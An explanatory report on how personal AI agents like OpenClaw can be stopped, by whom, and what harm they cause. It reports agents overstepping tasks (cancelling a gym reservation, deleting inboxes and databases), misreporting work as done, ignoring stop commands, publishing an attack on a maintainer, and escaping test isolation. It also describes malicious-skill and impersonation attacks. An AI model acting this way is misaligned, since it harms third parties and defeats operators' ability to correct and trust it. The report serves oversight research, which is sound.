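# Who should be able to disable a personal AI agent, and under what conditions

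## What is a personal AI agent, and at which points can it be stopped?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts, files and tools. It can answer questions as a chatbot does, but it can also act, for example by sending an email, filling in a form or paying a bill. Some agents run in a company's data centre and others on an ordinary computer at home, where they work around the clock and mostly unwatched. The person who installs and runs the agent is its operator. A vendor is a company that supplies something the agent depends on, such as the model, the agent program or a store of add-ons. A third party is anyone else the agent affects, such as the recipient of an email it wrote.

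To disable an agent is to make it unable to act, temporarily or permanently. Operators, vendors, courts and third parties can all have reasons to do this, and they may disagree about who should have the power. Their disagreement is largely about law and fairness, but a right to disable an agent is of little use to someone who cannot access any part that the agent needs.

### How an agent on a home computer works

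OpenClaw is a widely used open-source agent program. According to a freeCodeCamp tutorial, it collected 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub within its first week, in late January 2026. The operator writes to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another messaging service. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that each installation has a single trusted operator.

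Its central part is a program called the Gateway, which runs continuously in the background. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one Gateway per computer, which holds all the messaging connections and which the operating system is set to restart automatically. When a message arrives, the Gateway sends the model a text containing standing instructions, the conversation so far, and a list of available skills. The model returns either a plain reply or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, for instance to open a web page or send an email. The Gateway carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a plain reply.

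So the model never touches the operator's accounts directly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, builds on this division between the model and the program that acts for it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the account executes that request. Text refusing to shut down would also do nothing until a program acted on it. Ordinary measures such as revoking a password or cutting a connection therefore work whatever the model produces.

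The agent's memory is also stored outside the model. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the text files that make up this working memory: operating instructions, a persona, daily logs and a file of long-term notes. OpenClaw keeps configuration, credentials and session records in a separate directory. It advises operators to back up the workspace to a private online repository, from which they can copy it to a new machine.

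An agent of this kind also acts when nobody has messaged it. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, scheduled jobs run inside the Gateway, not the model, and the program saves them in a database, so they survive a restart. Some jobs prompt the model at a set time, while others just run a command or script. A recurring prompt called a "heartbeat" also tells the agent to check whether anything needs attention. In freeCodeCamp's sample configuration, it runs every thirty minutes between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. The agent stays silent when it has nothing to report, according to ClawDocs' *Core concepts*, an unofficial guide. Hermes Agent, another personal agent program, also has a scheduler whose jobs survive a restart, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

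Add-ons extend what the agent can do. A skill is a folder of written instructions that the model reads when a task requires them. Operators write their own skills or download them from ClawHub, a public store. Connectors are separate processes that link the program to services such as Google Calendar. To use any outside service, the program needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens for the operator's email, messaging and model accounts.

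### Where the model runs, and where the program runs

In the set-up that freeCodeCamp teaches, the program runs on the operator's home computer. On every turn of the loop, it sends text over the internet to the vendor that runs the model, using a key tied to the operator's account. The vendor can refuse these requests at any time, but it has no comparable control over the program, the schedule or the memory files, which are stored on the operator's disk.

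An operator with a capable graphics card can replace the hosted model with an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ollama, whose software runs models locally, recommends gemma4, which needs about 16 GB of graphics memory, and qwen3.5, which needs about 11 GB, for use with OpenClaw. AMD's *Running OpenClaw Locally with Lemonade Server* describes a similar setup, in which both the agent program and the model run on the operator's hardware. Once the downloads finish, the agent can keep working without a vendor answering its requests.

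An operator using an open-weight model can still depend on a company, though, just as a customer of a closed model does. Ollama, for example, also offers qwen3.5 from its own servers. Who can stop the model depends on whose machine runs it. An operator can easily switch between their own machine and a company's, because one Ollama command starts OpenClaw with a different model and the Gateway restarts automatically to use it.

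With a fully hosted agent, by contrast, the vendor runs the program, the model, the memory and the schedule, and the operator has a login. The vendor can pause, disable or delete the whole agent, while the operator has whatever off switch the vendor provides. Some people use a mixed setup, running OpenClaw on a rented server. The hosting company can then shut down the machine, even though it supplies neither the model nor the program.

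### From six sites to one house

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agentic system: the model, the interfaces through which the agent program acts on tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors, and the power supply. Control over these is typically divided among the model provider, the company deploying the agent, a cloud operator, a chip maker or regulator, and a utility or data centre. Halting the system at only one of these places leaves something running. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found none that provides for halting a system at several places together.

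Perez's list fits a business deployment spread over several firms' servers. In a home, several of its points merge. The program's server and processor are a single box under a desk, and one person controls both the box and its power socket. If an open-weight model runs on the same box, that person also controls the model's server. The processor hardly counts as a separate point, because export controls govern who may acquire a chip, not what it does once it is in somebody's house. The interfaces should be split in two, because outside companies control the accounts while the operator controls the installed add-ons. The home network should be added, because email, outside accounts and any hosted model depend on it.

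| Point | Who controls it | What a stop there does | What keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program (the process) | Operator | Ends the loop, the schedule and the messaging connections | Saved jobs, which resume if the program restarts |
| Machine | Operator, or the hosting company for a rented server | Ends everything running on it | A copy of the agent on another machine |
| Model access | Vendor for a hosted model, operator for a local one | No further output from that model | The program, script jobs, any backup model, requests already issued |
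| Credentials | Operator and the company behind each account | Shuts the agent out of that account | The program and every other account |
| Add-ons | Operator for the installed copy, the store for new downloads | Removes a set of instructions or a connection | General tools such as the browser |
| Network | Operator at the router, or the internet provider | Blocks email and any hosted model | A local model, local files and the schedule |
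| Power | Operator at the socket, or the electricity company | Ends all local activity at once | Anything already under way on other companies' systems |

Who controls each part of an agent depends on the set-up. With a fully hosted agent, the vendor controls the program, the machine and the model access. With a fully local one, an outsider who has no access to the house can act only on the accounts, the internet line and the electricity. Cutting off the internet or electricity would also affect everyone else who lives there, so in practice the outsider's only targeted way to stop the agent is through the accounts it uses. A company that closes one of those accounts has no control over the others.

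### What "off" can mean

Disabling an agent can mean stopping it permanently or pausing it. A pause keeps the agent's memory and settings so that it can resume. Revoking authority, by contrast, takes away the credential for an account, so the program may keep running but cannot get into that account. Deleting removes files.

In practice, one of these acts can happen without the others, which sometimes surprises the operator. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* describes an uninstaller that preselects only the background service for removal. The operator must choose separately to delete the stored state, the workspace and the desktop app. If someone removes the command-line program first, the service can keep running without it. Deletion also doesn't revoke credentials, so a mail token stays valid at the mail company after the file containing it is deleted, and anyone with a copy can still use it.

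OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* lists the steps for handling a suspected break-in. The operator first ends the process, closes off network access and blocks risky conversations, then replaces the passwords and keys, and then reviews the logs. The procedure does not include deletion, which could destroy the logs and transcripts needed as evidence.

How an agent is stopped matters as well as the point at which it is stopped. The industrial machinery standard IEC 60204-1, which Perez cites, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. The distinction exists because an abrupt halt can itself do harm. In a chemical plant, for example, the running process controls heat and pressure, and switching it off without preparation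 may release them.

Pulling the plug on a home agent is a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop would let the program close its current run and save its records before it exits. OpenClaw advises people who start the agent from an outside scheduler to follow this pattern by sending a termination signal after, for example, ten minutes, then forcing the program to quit if it is still running a minute later. A category 2 stop would abort the run but leave the Gateway running, with its memory and connections intact.

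The purpose of a controlled stop is to reach a "safe state", a phrase that the European Union's AI Act uses in its rule on interrupting high-risk systems but, as Perez points out, never defines. For a home agent, a reasonable definition would be that no run is in progress, no job is due to start one, no transaction is half finished and the logs are intact. An agent that has cancelled the operator's old insurance but not yet bought the new policy is not in a safe state, even if it is completely switched off. However, a controlled stop takes time, during which the agent may do more damage, and it relies on the program behaving as designed. If an intruder has taken over the program, cutting it off at once is probably better.

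### One agent, cut at each point

The freeCodeCamp tutorial describes how a developer, AJ Stuyvenberg, had OpenClaw handle emails with car dealers over several days and got $4,200 off the price. Suppose a similar errand goes wrong. An operator who wants a used car runs OpenClaw at home with a hosted model. The agent has already paid one dealer a $200 deposit and has created a job that writes to everyone on its list of dealers at nine each morning. One address on the list belongs to a stranger who has nothing to sell and has complained twice.

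The operator sees the complaint on a phone during the nine o'clock run and types a message. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists twenty English phrases, including "stop", "please stop" and "halt", that abort the current run if the operator sends one on its own. "Stop emailing that man" is not on the list, so by default the program passes it to the model as guidance during the run, and whether the emails stop depends on the model's next output. A listed phrase ends the run but leaves the job scheduled, so the stranger gets another email the next morning unless the operator also disables the job. If the agent had started a separate background process, the operator would need another command to end it.

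Killing the Gateway process can make things slightly worse. The operating system restarts it, and OpenClaw gives a scheduled agent job one fresh retry if it broke off before delivering its result. The retry includes a prompt to check what the earlier attempt did, but OpenClaw does not guarantee that an interrupted action happens only once, so the stranger may receive the same email twice. To prevent the restart, the operator has to stop the background service, not just the process.

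Switching off the computer stops the emails only while it is off. When it comes back on, the program reschedules the overdue job. A second machine with a copy of the workspace would have any notes about the errand but not the schedule or the mail credentials, which someone would have to copy or set up separately.

If the model's vendor closes the operator's account, the program tries another login with the same vendor and then the next model on a backup list, according to OpenSkyNet's *Model Failover*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation. In freeCodeCamp's sample configuration, both the main model and the backup come from Anthropic, so losing access to that company would make both unavailable. With a local model as the backup, the emails would continue. They would also continue without a model if the nine o'clock job were a script that sends a fixed text.

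The mail company can do better by revoking the agent's access. The agent then can't send any more messages from that account, whichever model it uses and wherever that model runs. The revocation has to cover every way in, including a webmail session left open in the agent's browser. Perez warns that a program denied one tool may retry, substitute another or take a different route. An agent that also has the stranger's phone number might turn to WhatsApp. The agent's other work for its operator continues, which is an advantage if the emails were the only fault.

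Withdrawing an add-on achieves much less. If ClawHub removed the skill the agent used to write to dealers, new users could not download it, but the copy on the operator's disk would still work. If the operator deleted that copy, the agent would lose a page of instructions but keep its access to email.

Unplugging the router pauses the emails, but it also cuts off the rest of the household's internet traffic. The operator can no longer send the agent a "stop" message over WhatsApp and has to use the computer itself. The agent's schedule is unaffected, so the emails resume when the connection returns. Cutting the power stops the agent mid-step, but the same retry will run when it next starts. It may also corrupt the logs, as Perez notes, and the operator needs those to find out who received what.

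Stopping the agent at any of these points does not undo what it has already done outside the home computer. The emails stay in the stranger's inbox and the dealer keeps the deposit. If the agent had used the mail company's own "send later" function, Friday's message would go out on Friday even if the home computer no longer existed. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stopping, and also lists calendar entries, orders and altered database records. Getting the deposit back or apologising to the stranger takes a new action, which requires a working account and a record of what happened. So the operator in this case would do well to abort the run, disable the job, revoke the mail access if messages still go out, and read the logs before deleting anything.

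There are at least four answers to who should be able to use these points, regardless of who controls them today. Under operator-only control, only the operator can disable the agent. Vendor revocation allows a company to disable it by withdrawing a model, account, licence, update or add-on it controls. Under an escrowed shutdown, an independent party holds the power to disable the agent and may use it only on agreed conditions. A legal shutdown requires an order or authorisation from a court or public authority.

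## What harm can a personal agent do to other people, and how is it stopped now?

The stranger who kept getting emails about used cars suffered a small harm that the operator never wanted. An agent can also cause harm because its operator intends it, because the agent makes a mistake or does more than it was asked, or because an attacker takes it over with a deceptive message or a malicious add-on. The cause largely determines whether the operator will help stop the harm. Most operators would stop an agent that had made a mistake or overstepped, once they knew about it. An operator who intended the harm won't, and one whose agent has been taken over may not notice anything wrong.

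### When the agent goes beyond its task

In a case made public in August 2026, an Australian named Andrew asked his OpenClaw agent to get him into a popular morning gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed, then removed another person from a waiting list. *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (IBTimes UK, 2026) instead reports that the agent cancelled the other person's reservation, which moved Andrew up the list. Andrew had asked only for a place in the class. Stopping the agent would have done little for the other gym member, who had already lost their place and needed it back.

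An experiment from the weeks after OpenClaw's release shows more clearly how agents go wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines, each with its own storage and access to email and the chat service Discord. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line and could rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

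One agent was asked to delete a confidential email but had no tool for deleting mail. It disabled its whole email client instead and said the problem was fixed, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*. Other agents got stuck in loops that used up computing resources, or passed libellous claims to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not. An operator who asks an agent whether it has stopped emailing someone should therefore also check the outbox.

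The operator also cannot count on the agent to report a problem. Shapira and colleagues rate their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 2 agent can carry out a well-defined task, such as sending an email, but it lacks the ability that defines level 3, which is to reliably recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person.

The study's eleven cases show what can happen but don't measure how often it does, because the researchers were trying to break the agents and needed only one success to prove a weakness. The agents were also less independent than they are reputed to be. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and scheduled jobs often failed to run, partly because of bugs that a later version of OpenClaw addressed.

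### When the operator may have meant it

Deliberate harm is harder to document than accidental harm because an operator who uses an agent to target someone has good reason to stay hidden. The best-known case of 2026 may or may not have been deliberate.

In February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library maintained by volunteers. The change was for a task that Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, had written up for beginners. Willison (2026), a blogger who followed the case, thought the change was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint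 that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

The agent's post persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, the maintainer, estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair in an article that quoted Shambaugh saying things an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article. The agent published an apology but left the attack online.

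The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. The operator said that the agent was a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and that they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The operator did not know when some of those lines had appeared, and the agent could edit the file.

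Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence for autonomy is a record of the account's activity, in which he found that the post came eight hours into an unbroken 59-hour run. These are one victim's estimates, made without logs from the operator's machine. 404 Media is more sceptical of such stories in general, because many people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

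Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator asked for the attack, since an agent that drifts into one could also carry one out on request. For victims, he is probably right. But the distinction matters for deciding who should be able to stop the agent. A victim can appeal to a careless operator, but someone else has to act if the operator is malicious, and the two cases look the same from outside.

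The operator had also made it hard for anyone else to see what the agent was doing. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine under its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account then went inactive.

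### When someone else takes the agent over

In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some gave away sensitive information. Intruders also got in by impersonating the owner, and in some cases they gained partial control of the system. The agents resisted other attempts, including a request to help forge the sender of an email.

Operators unknowingly install malicious add-ons, or skills. According to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the model follows a skill's instructions with all of the agent's access, so the skill's author can use the agent's logged-in accounts and doesn't need a conventional software exploit.

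Malicious skills appeared on ClawHub, the skill store, almost as soon as it opened. SC Media reported that Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. ClawHub responded by screening skills automatically. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked, including one padded with 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file large enough for many scanners to skip.

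Two of the five were disguised as assistants for users of the trading site TradingView. According to their instructions, the skills would not work until the agent completed a preliminary step, which sent it to a web page with a command to run. The command was scrambled, so a reader could not easily see that it downloaded a program that steals data from Macs.

A theft like this mainly harms the operator. Another skill, letssendit, could also hurt outsiders. Its instructions led the agents that installed it to pool cryptocurrency in its author's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the author bought a new token at its lowest price, before allocating any to them. When the token then went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the author could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 describes the scheme but gives no count of victims.

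Takeovers are also the hardest harm to stop. In the early campaigns, some skills created a scheduled job that kept the attacker's connection open after the operator removed the skill. OpenClaw deleted the five skills from the store after Unit 42 reported them, but that did not remove copies or scheduled jobs already on home computers. An attacker who has the operator's passwords can also continue the attack without the agent.

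### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

A built-in switch did not end the harm in any of these cases. Perez studied how often one does, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

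The models assessed whether the AI system was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped it, and whether it could feasibly have been stopped. Perez used rules set in advance to resolve differences between their answers, and personally decided those involving agentic systems or physical harm.

The AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 incidents. In 972 of the other 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counts something as a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so an apology, a later patch or a lawsuit doesn't count. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez codes the incident as having no stop.

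The other 241 incidents divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| Private decision | 76 | An organisation withdraws its own system, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016 |
| Administrative or executive order | 58 | A public authority intervenes, as when US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 |
| Court order | 41 | A judge halts the system, as in the case of facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
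| Infrastructure cut-off | 34 | A platform or cloud provider cuts the system off |
| Built-in technical stop | 32 | A mechanism inside the system halts it in real time |

Institutions account for 209 of the 241 stops. The figure for built-in stops is probably too low, because when a built-in mechanism prevents an accident without anyone noticing, nobody has a reason to report it.

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, no stop was available, though one could have been. Of these, 506 lacked a legal authority to compel or carry out a technically possible stop, and 126 lacked the technology. That split depends partly on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. Perez counted them as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to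 remove them, but someone who emphasizes how hard such content is to filter could count many of them as technical gaps.

The proportions reverse for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited human supervision. Of the 1,213 incidents, 120 involved such systems. No stop was available in 35 of these, and in 30 of those 35 the missing element was technical. Perez concludes that when an autonomous system can't be stopped, people more often lack the means than the authority to stop it.

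Applying this to personal agents would be a mistake without more evidence, because only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Another 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and one involved some other system. A car that cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky needs better hazard detection before anything can stop it in time. An agent on a home computer can already be stopped by ending its process and revoking its passwords, but the person it is harming can't do either.

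Perez's totals show that nothing stopped 82 of the 120 agentic systems, and that 35 of those 82 had no available stop. They imply that somebody had a way to stop the other 47, more than half of the 82, and did not use it. The split between legal and technical gaps obscures this. The matplotlib case looks like one of these, at least for the six days in which the agent kept running.

All the figures on agentic systems are fairly uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on the feasibility of a stop in only about 60%. On a scale that corrects for agreement by chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The models agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. The choice between a legal and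 a technical gap has no agreement score. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the coding of 5.

The database is biased towards visible and recent harms, but half of its incidents still date from 2024 or earlier, well before OpenClaw existed. It therefore provides very little evidence about software that people run at home. The finding that most reported harms run to completion is more reliable. It holds when Perez keeps only the incidents on which both models agreed, and deciding the contested cases the other way raises the share from 80% to about 86%.

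Stops were more common for agentic systems (32%) than for non-agentic ones (18%), although Perez cannot tell whether this is because agentic systems are more dangerous or because people are warier of them. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. A robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

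### What a third party can do without a switch

People harmed by an agent usually have no access to the program, the machine or the model. They can still block the agent from their own systems, report it to a company whose service it uses, or sue.

Blocking an agent is the quickest way to stop it, and it does not require knowing whose agent it is. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to detect and stop the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, Perez reports.

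These were a company's test agents, far more numerous than the agents in any home, but Hugging Face was in the same position as a gym or a volunteer project. It could secure its own systems but could not switch off the agents. It also had specialists on hand, while most private people have only a spam filter. Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code on matplotlib's pages, but he could not block the attack, because it appeared on the agent's own website.

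The law on blocking is not fully settled. Perez points out that the technical ability to block visitors does not by itself give a company the legal right to do so. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that was automatically copying data from its site. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and a US appeals court upheld the injunction twice. In November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, a district court found that LinkedIn's user agreement validly prohibited the copying, and hiQ then agreed to a permanent injunction against itself. Because LinkedIn won through its contract and a settlement, the case did not establish a general right to exclude automated visitors.

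When blocking fails, a court can sometimes order the operator of an automated program to stop. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay had failed to keep out Bidder's Edge's program by blocking its internet addresses and posting instructions that it should stay away. The court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, on the theory that the program was trespassing on eBay's equipment. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court limited that theory, holding that an electronic message is not a trespass if it "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning", though the sender may be liable on other grounds.

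Under *Hamidi*, the stranger in the car-buying example would probably lose a trespass claim in California, because one email a day does no damage to a mail server. The gym is in a better position because it can repair the flaw, and it may also have a contract claim like LinkedIn's if its members have accepted terms of use. A case against an agent that floods a small website until it slows down would be closer to *eBay*.

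People can report an agent to a company whose service it uses, such as its mail provider or GitHub, but the company decides whether to cut off the agent's access to that service. US law requires platforms to act in one narrow area. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person depicted in an intimate image published without consent can demand its removal, and the platform must comply within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover an insulting blog post about a programmer. Removal can also erase evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account, so that a public record would remain.

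A lawsuit can bring compensation as well as an order to stop, but it normally needs an identified defendant. English courts can make exceptions. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown* (2011), the High Court granted an injunction against unidentified people to stop them from spreading intimate images taken from a missing phone. Such an order may persuade a platform to act, but it will not by itself stop an agent running on an anonymous operator's computer.

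Even when everyone knows who ran the agent, it can be unclear who has to pay for the harm. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Stan (2026) found no clear answer in the law in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. The state also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety measures (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*) and missed warnings beforehand (YAC News, 2026, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*). Few people harmed by a personal agent could expect a state to sue on their behalf.

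Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, tie each one to a responsible operator and require platforms to enforce both. Without such rules, he had to publicly ask people who ran OpenClaw to check whether the agent was theirs.

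## Is it enough that the person running the agent can stop it?

Someone running a fully local agent already has something close to operator-only control, and there are good reasons for it. The operator knows what the agent is working on, and so can tell when stopping it would be harmless and when it would leave a household uninsured midway through a switch of policies. The operator is also often the first to lose money or files when something goes wrong, and can be held legally responsible for what the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

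Letting only the person running the agent stop it also avoids giving attackers another way in. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that security tester Jamieson O'Reilly did a quick search and found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet. Anyone who reached a misconfigured panel could read every credential the agent used. A stop channel that a vendor or regulator installed on every home agent would be a similar target, and a more valuable one if a single key worked on thousands of machines.

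All of this assumes that the operator can stop the agent, notices when something is wrong, wants to stop it, and can be reached by the people the agent affects, but each of these assumptions is sometimes false.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), lost control of her own AI agent. Given her job, inexperience with AI is an unlikely explanation. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini desktop computer and had worked well on a test inbox. In posts that Willison reproduces, Yue says she asked it to go through her real inbox too and suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

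The agent began deleting. Yue's screenshot shows that she asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing deletion commands. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. Tom's Hardware reports that she killed the processes there.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. One command in the screenshot refers to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover some.

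Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent program replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. This happens when a long session approaches the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, but her real one did, and by her account the instruction to wait was lost. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she had not worked out whether she had missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

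Compaction may explain why the deleting began, but it doesn't explain well why it continued, because the stop messages came later and were among the newest text in the conversation. More likely, they didn't match OpenClaw's list of stop phrases at the time, so the program passed them to the model. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) published a test release that added "stop openclaw" to the list, accepted exclamation marks after the phrases, and made the exact words "do not do that" a stop command. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the additions match what she typed. With the current list, her message at 6:01 would have aborted the run.

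An operator can avoid guessing at phrases by typing a command that starts with a slash, which the Gateway handles itself, according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*. But the how-to site All Things How warns that "/stop" in a chat ends only the current agent session, that the Gateway drops commands from senders not on its list of permitted users, and that a duplicate copy of the service may keep running after the operator shuts down the first. OpenClaw tells operators who want to end a background process from the chat to ask the agent to run the command that kills it, so stopping the process depends on the model again.

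### Instructions and enforced limits

Yue's "don't action" was an instruction. An instruction is text that the model reads along with everything else, and it works only if the model's output follows it. An enforced limit is a check outside the model. The agent program, the operating system or an outside company refuses a forbidden request, whatever the model produced. If Yue had given the agent a mail credential that allowed reading but not deleting, it could not have deleted her mail even after losing her instruction.

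A spending limit is more reliable when something outside the agent enforces it. An operator can tell a car-buying agent never to spend more than $200, and the agent will probably comply until a long negotiation pushes the instruction out of its context. If the operator instead gives it a prepaid card with $200 on it, the card issuer will decline any payment larger than the remaining balance.

It is hard to tell from a conversation whether an agent is limited by code or only by a prompt. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects for building AI companions and assistants. Sentient, an assistant, has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours. GAIA, another assistant, has a prompt telling the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, so a refusal lasts only as long as the model complies.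 An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for doing nothing. A user who receives an unwanted message can't tell whether a check failed, the model ignored its prompt, or the software worked as designed.

The same study includes interviews with ten people who had built or modified their own companions, six of whom had no prior programming experience. Many of their controls were advisory. One participant relied on an understanding that her agent would consult her before disclosing things about her. Another let her agent order takeaway food but had it ask for confirmation at the end. A third deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, because the agent had strongly suggested it. Enforced limits tended to come after something had gone wrong. One woman restricted her agent to read-only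 file access after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

Feng and colleagues did not run the software or check how the participants' systems were actually configured. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37 recruited through one social media platform, and nearly all regarded the agent as a romantic partner. That attachment may make them more reluctant to restrict an agent than someone who uses one to sort invoices. But a prompt differs from a check in code regardless of who uses the software, and the projects inspected included ordinary assistants such as OpenClaw.

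An enforced limit protects only as far as the operator understands it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete a company's live database, and the agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for a stop button to have helped.

### Between full delegation and shutdown

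Wang and colleagues classified how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. They searched two public incident collections holding 3,754 records, screened 950 candidates against the underlying news reports, and kept 695, from which they derived twelve types of failure. They also sorted the incidents by autonomy: in 453 a person was involved at each step, and in 242 the agent took the lead. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well. Their agreement, measured on the same kind of chance-corrected scale that Perez used, was 0.74 to 0.93 for the types of failure and 0.95 for autonomy.

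Five of the twelve types bear directly on whether an operator can stop an agent. An incident can count under more than one.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Of these, agent in the lead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 | A coding agent's faulty access check went out in more than 170 applications |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes |
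| The user sees the problem too late to prevent the effect | 60 | 54 | The nine-second deletion |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 | Yue's inbox |
| Nobody can undo or properly remedy the harm | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin |

Wang and colleagues conclude that users can easily hand over authority but have few ways to limit it other than switching the agent off. People who regained control often used a different route from the one they used to give instructions. A German man whose Alexa speaker started playing loud music at 2 a.m. could not stop it from his phone, and the music stopped only when police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker. Yue's run to the Mac mini is another example.

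Wang and colleagues list several ways approval steps can fail. The agent may skip the step, the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, or the person approving may stop reading the requests. An agent can also inherit the approver's powers. At Amazon, a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

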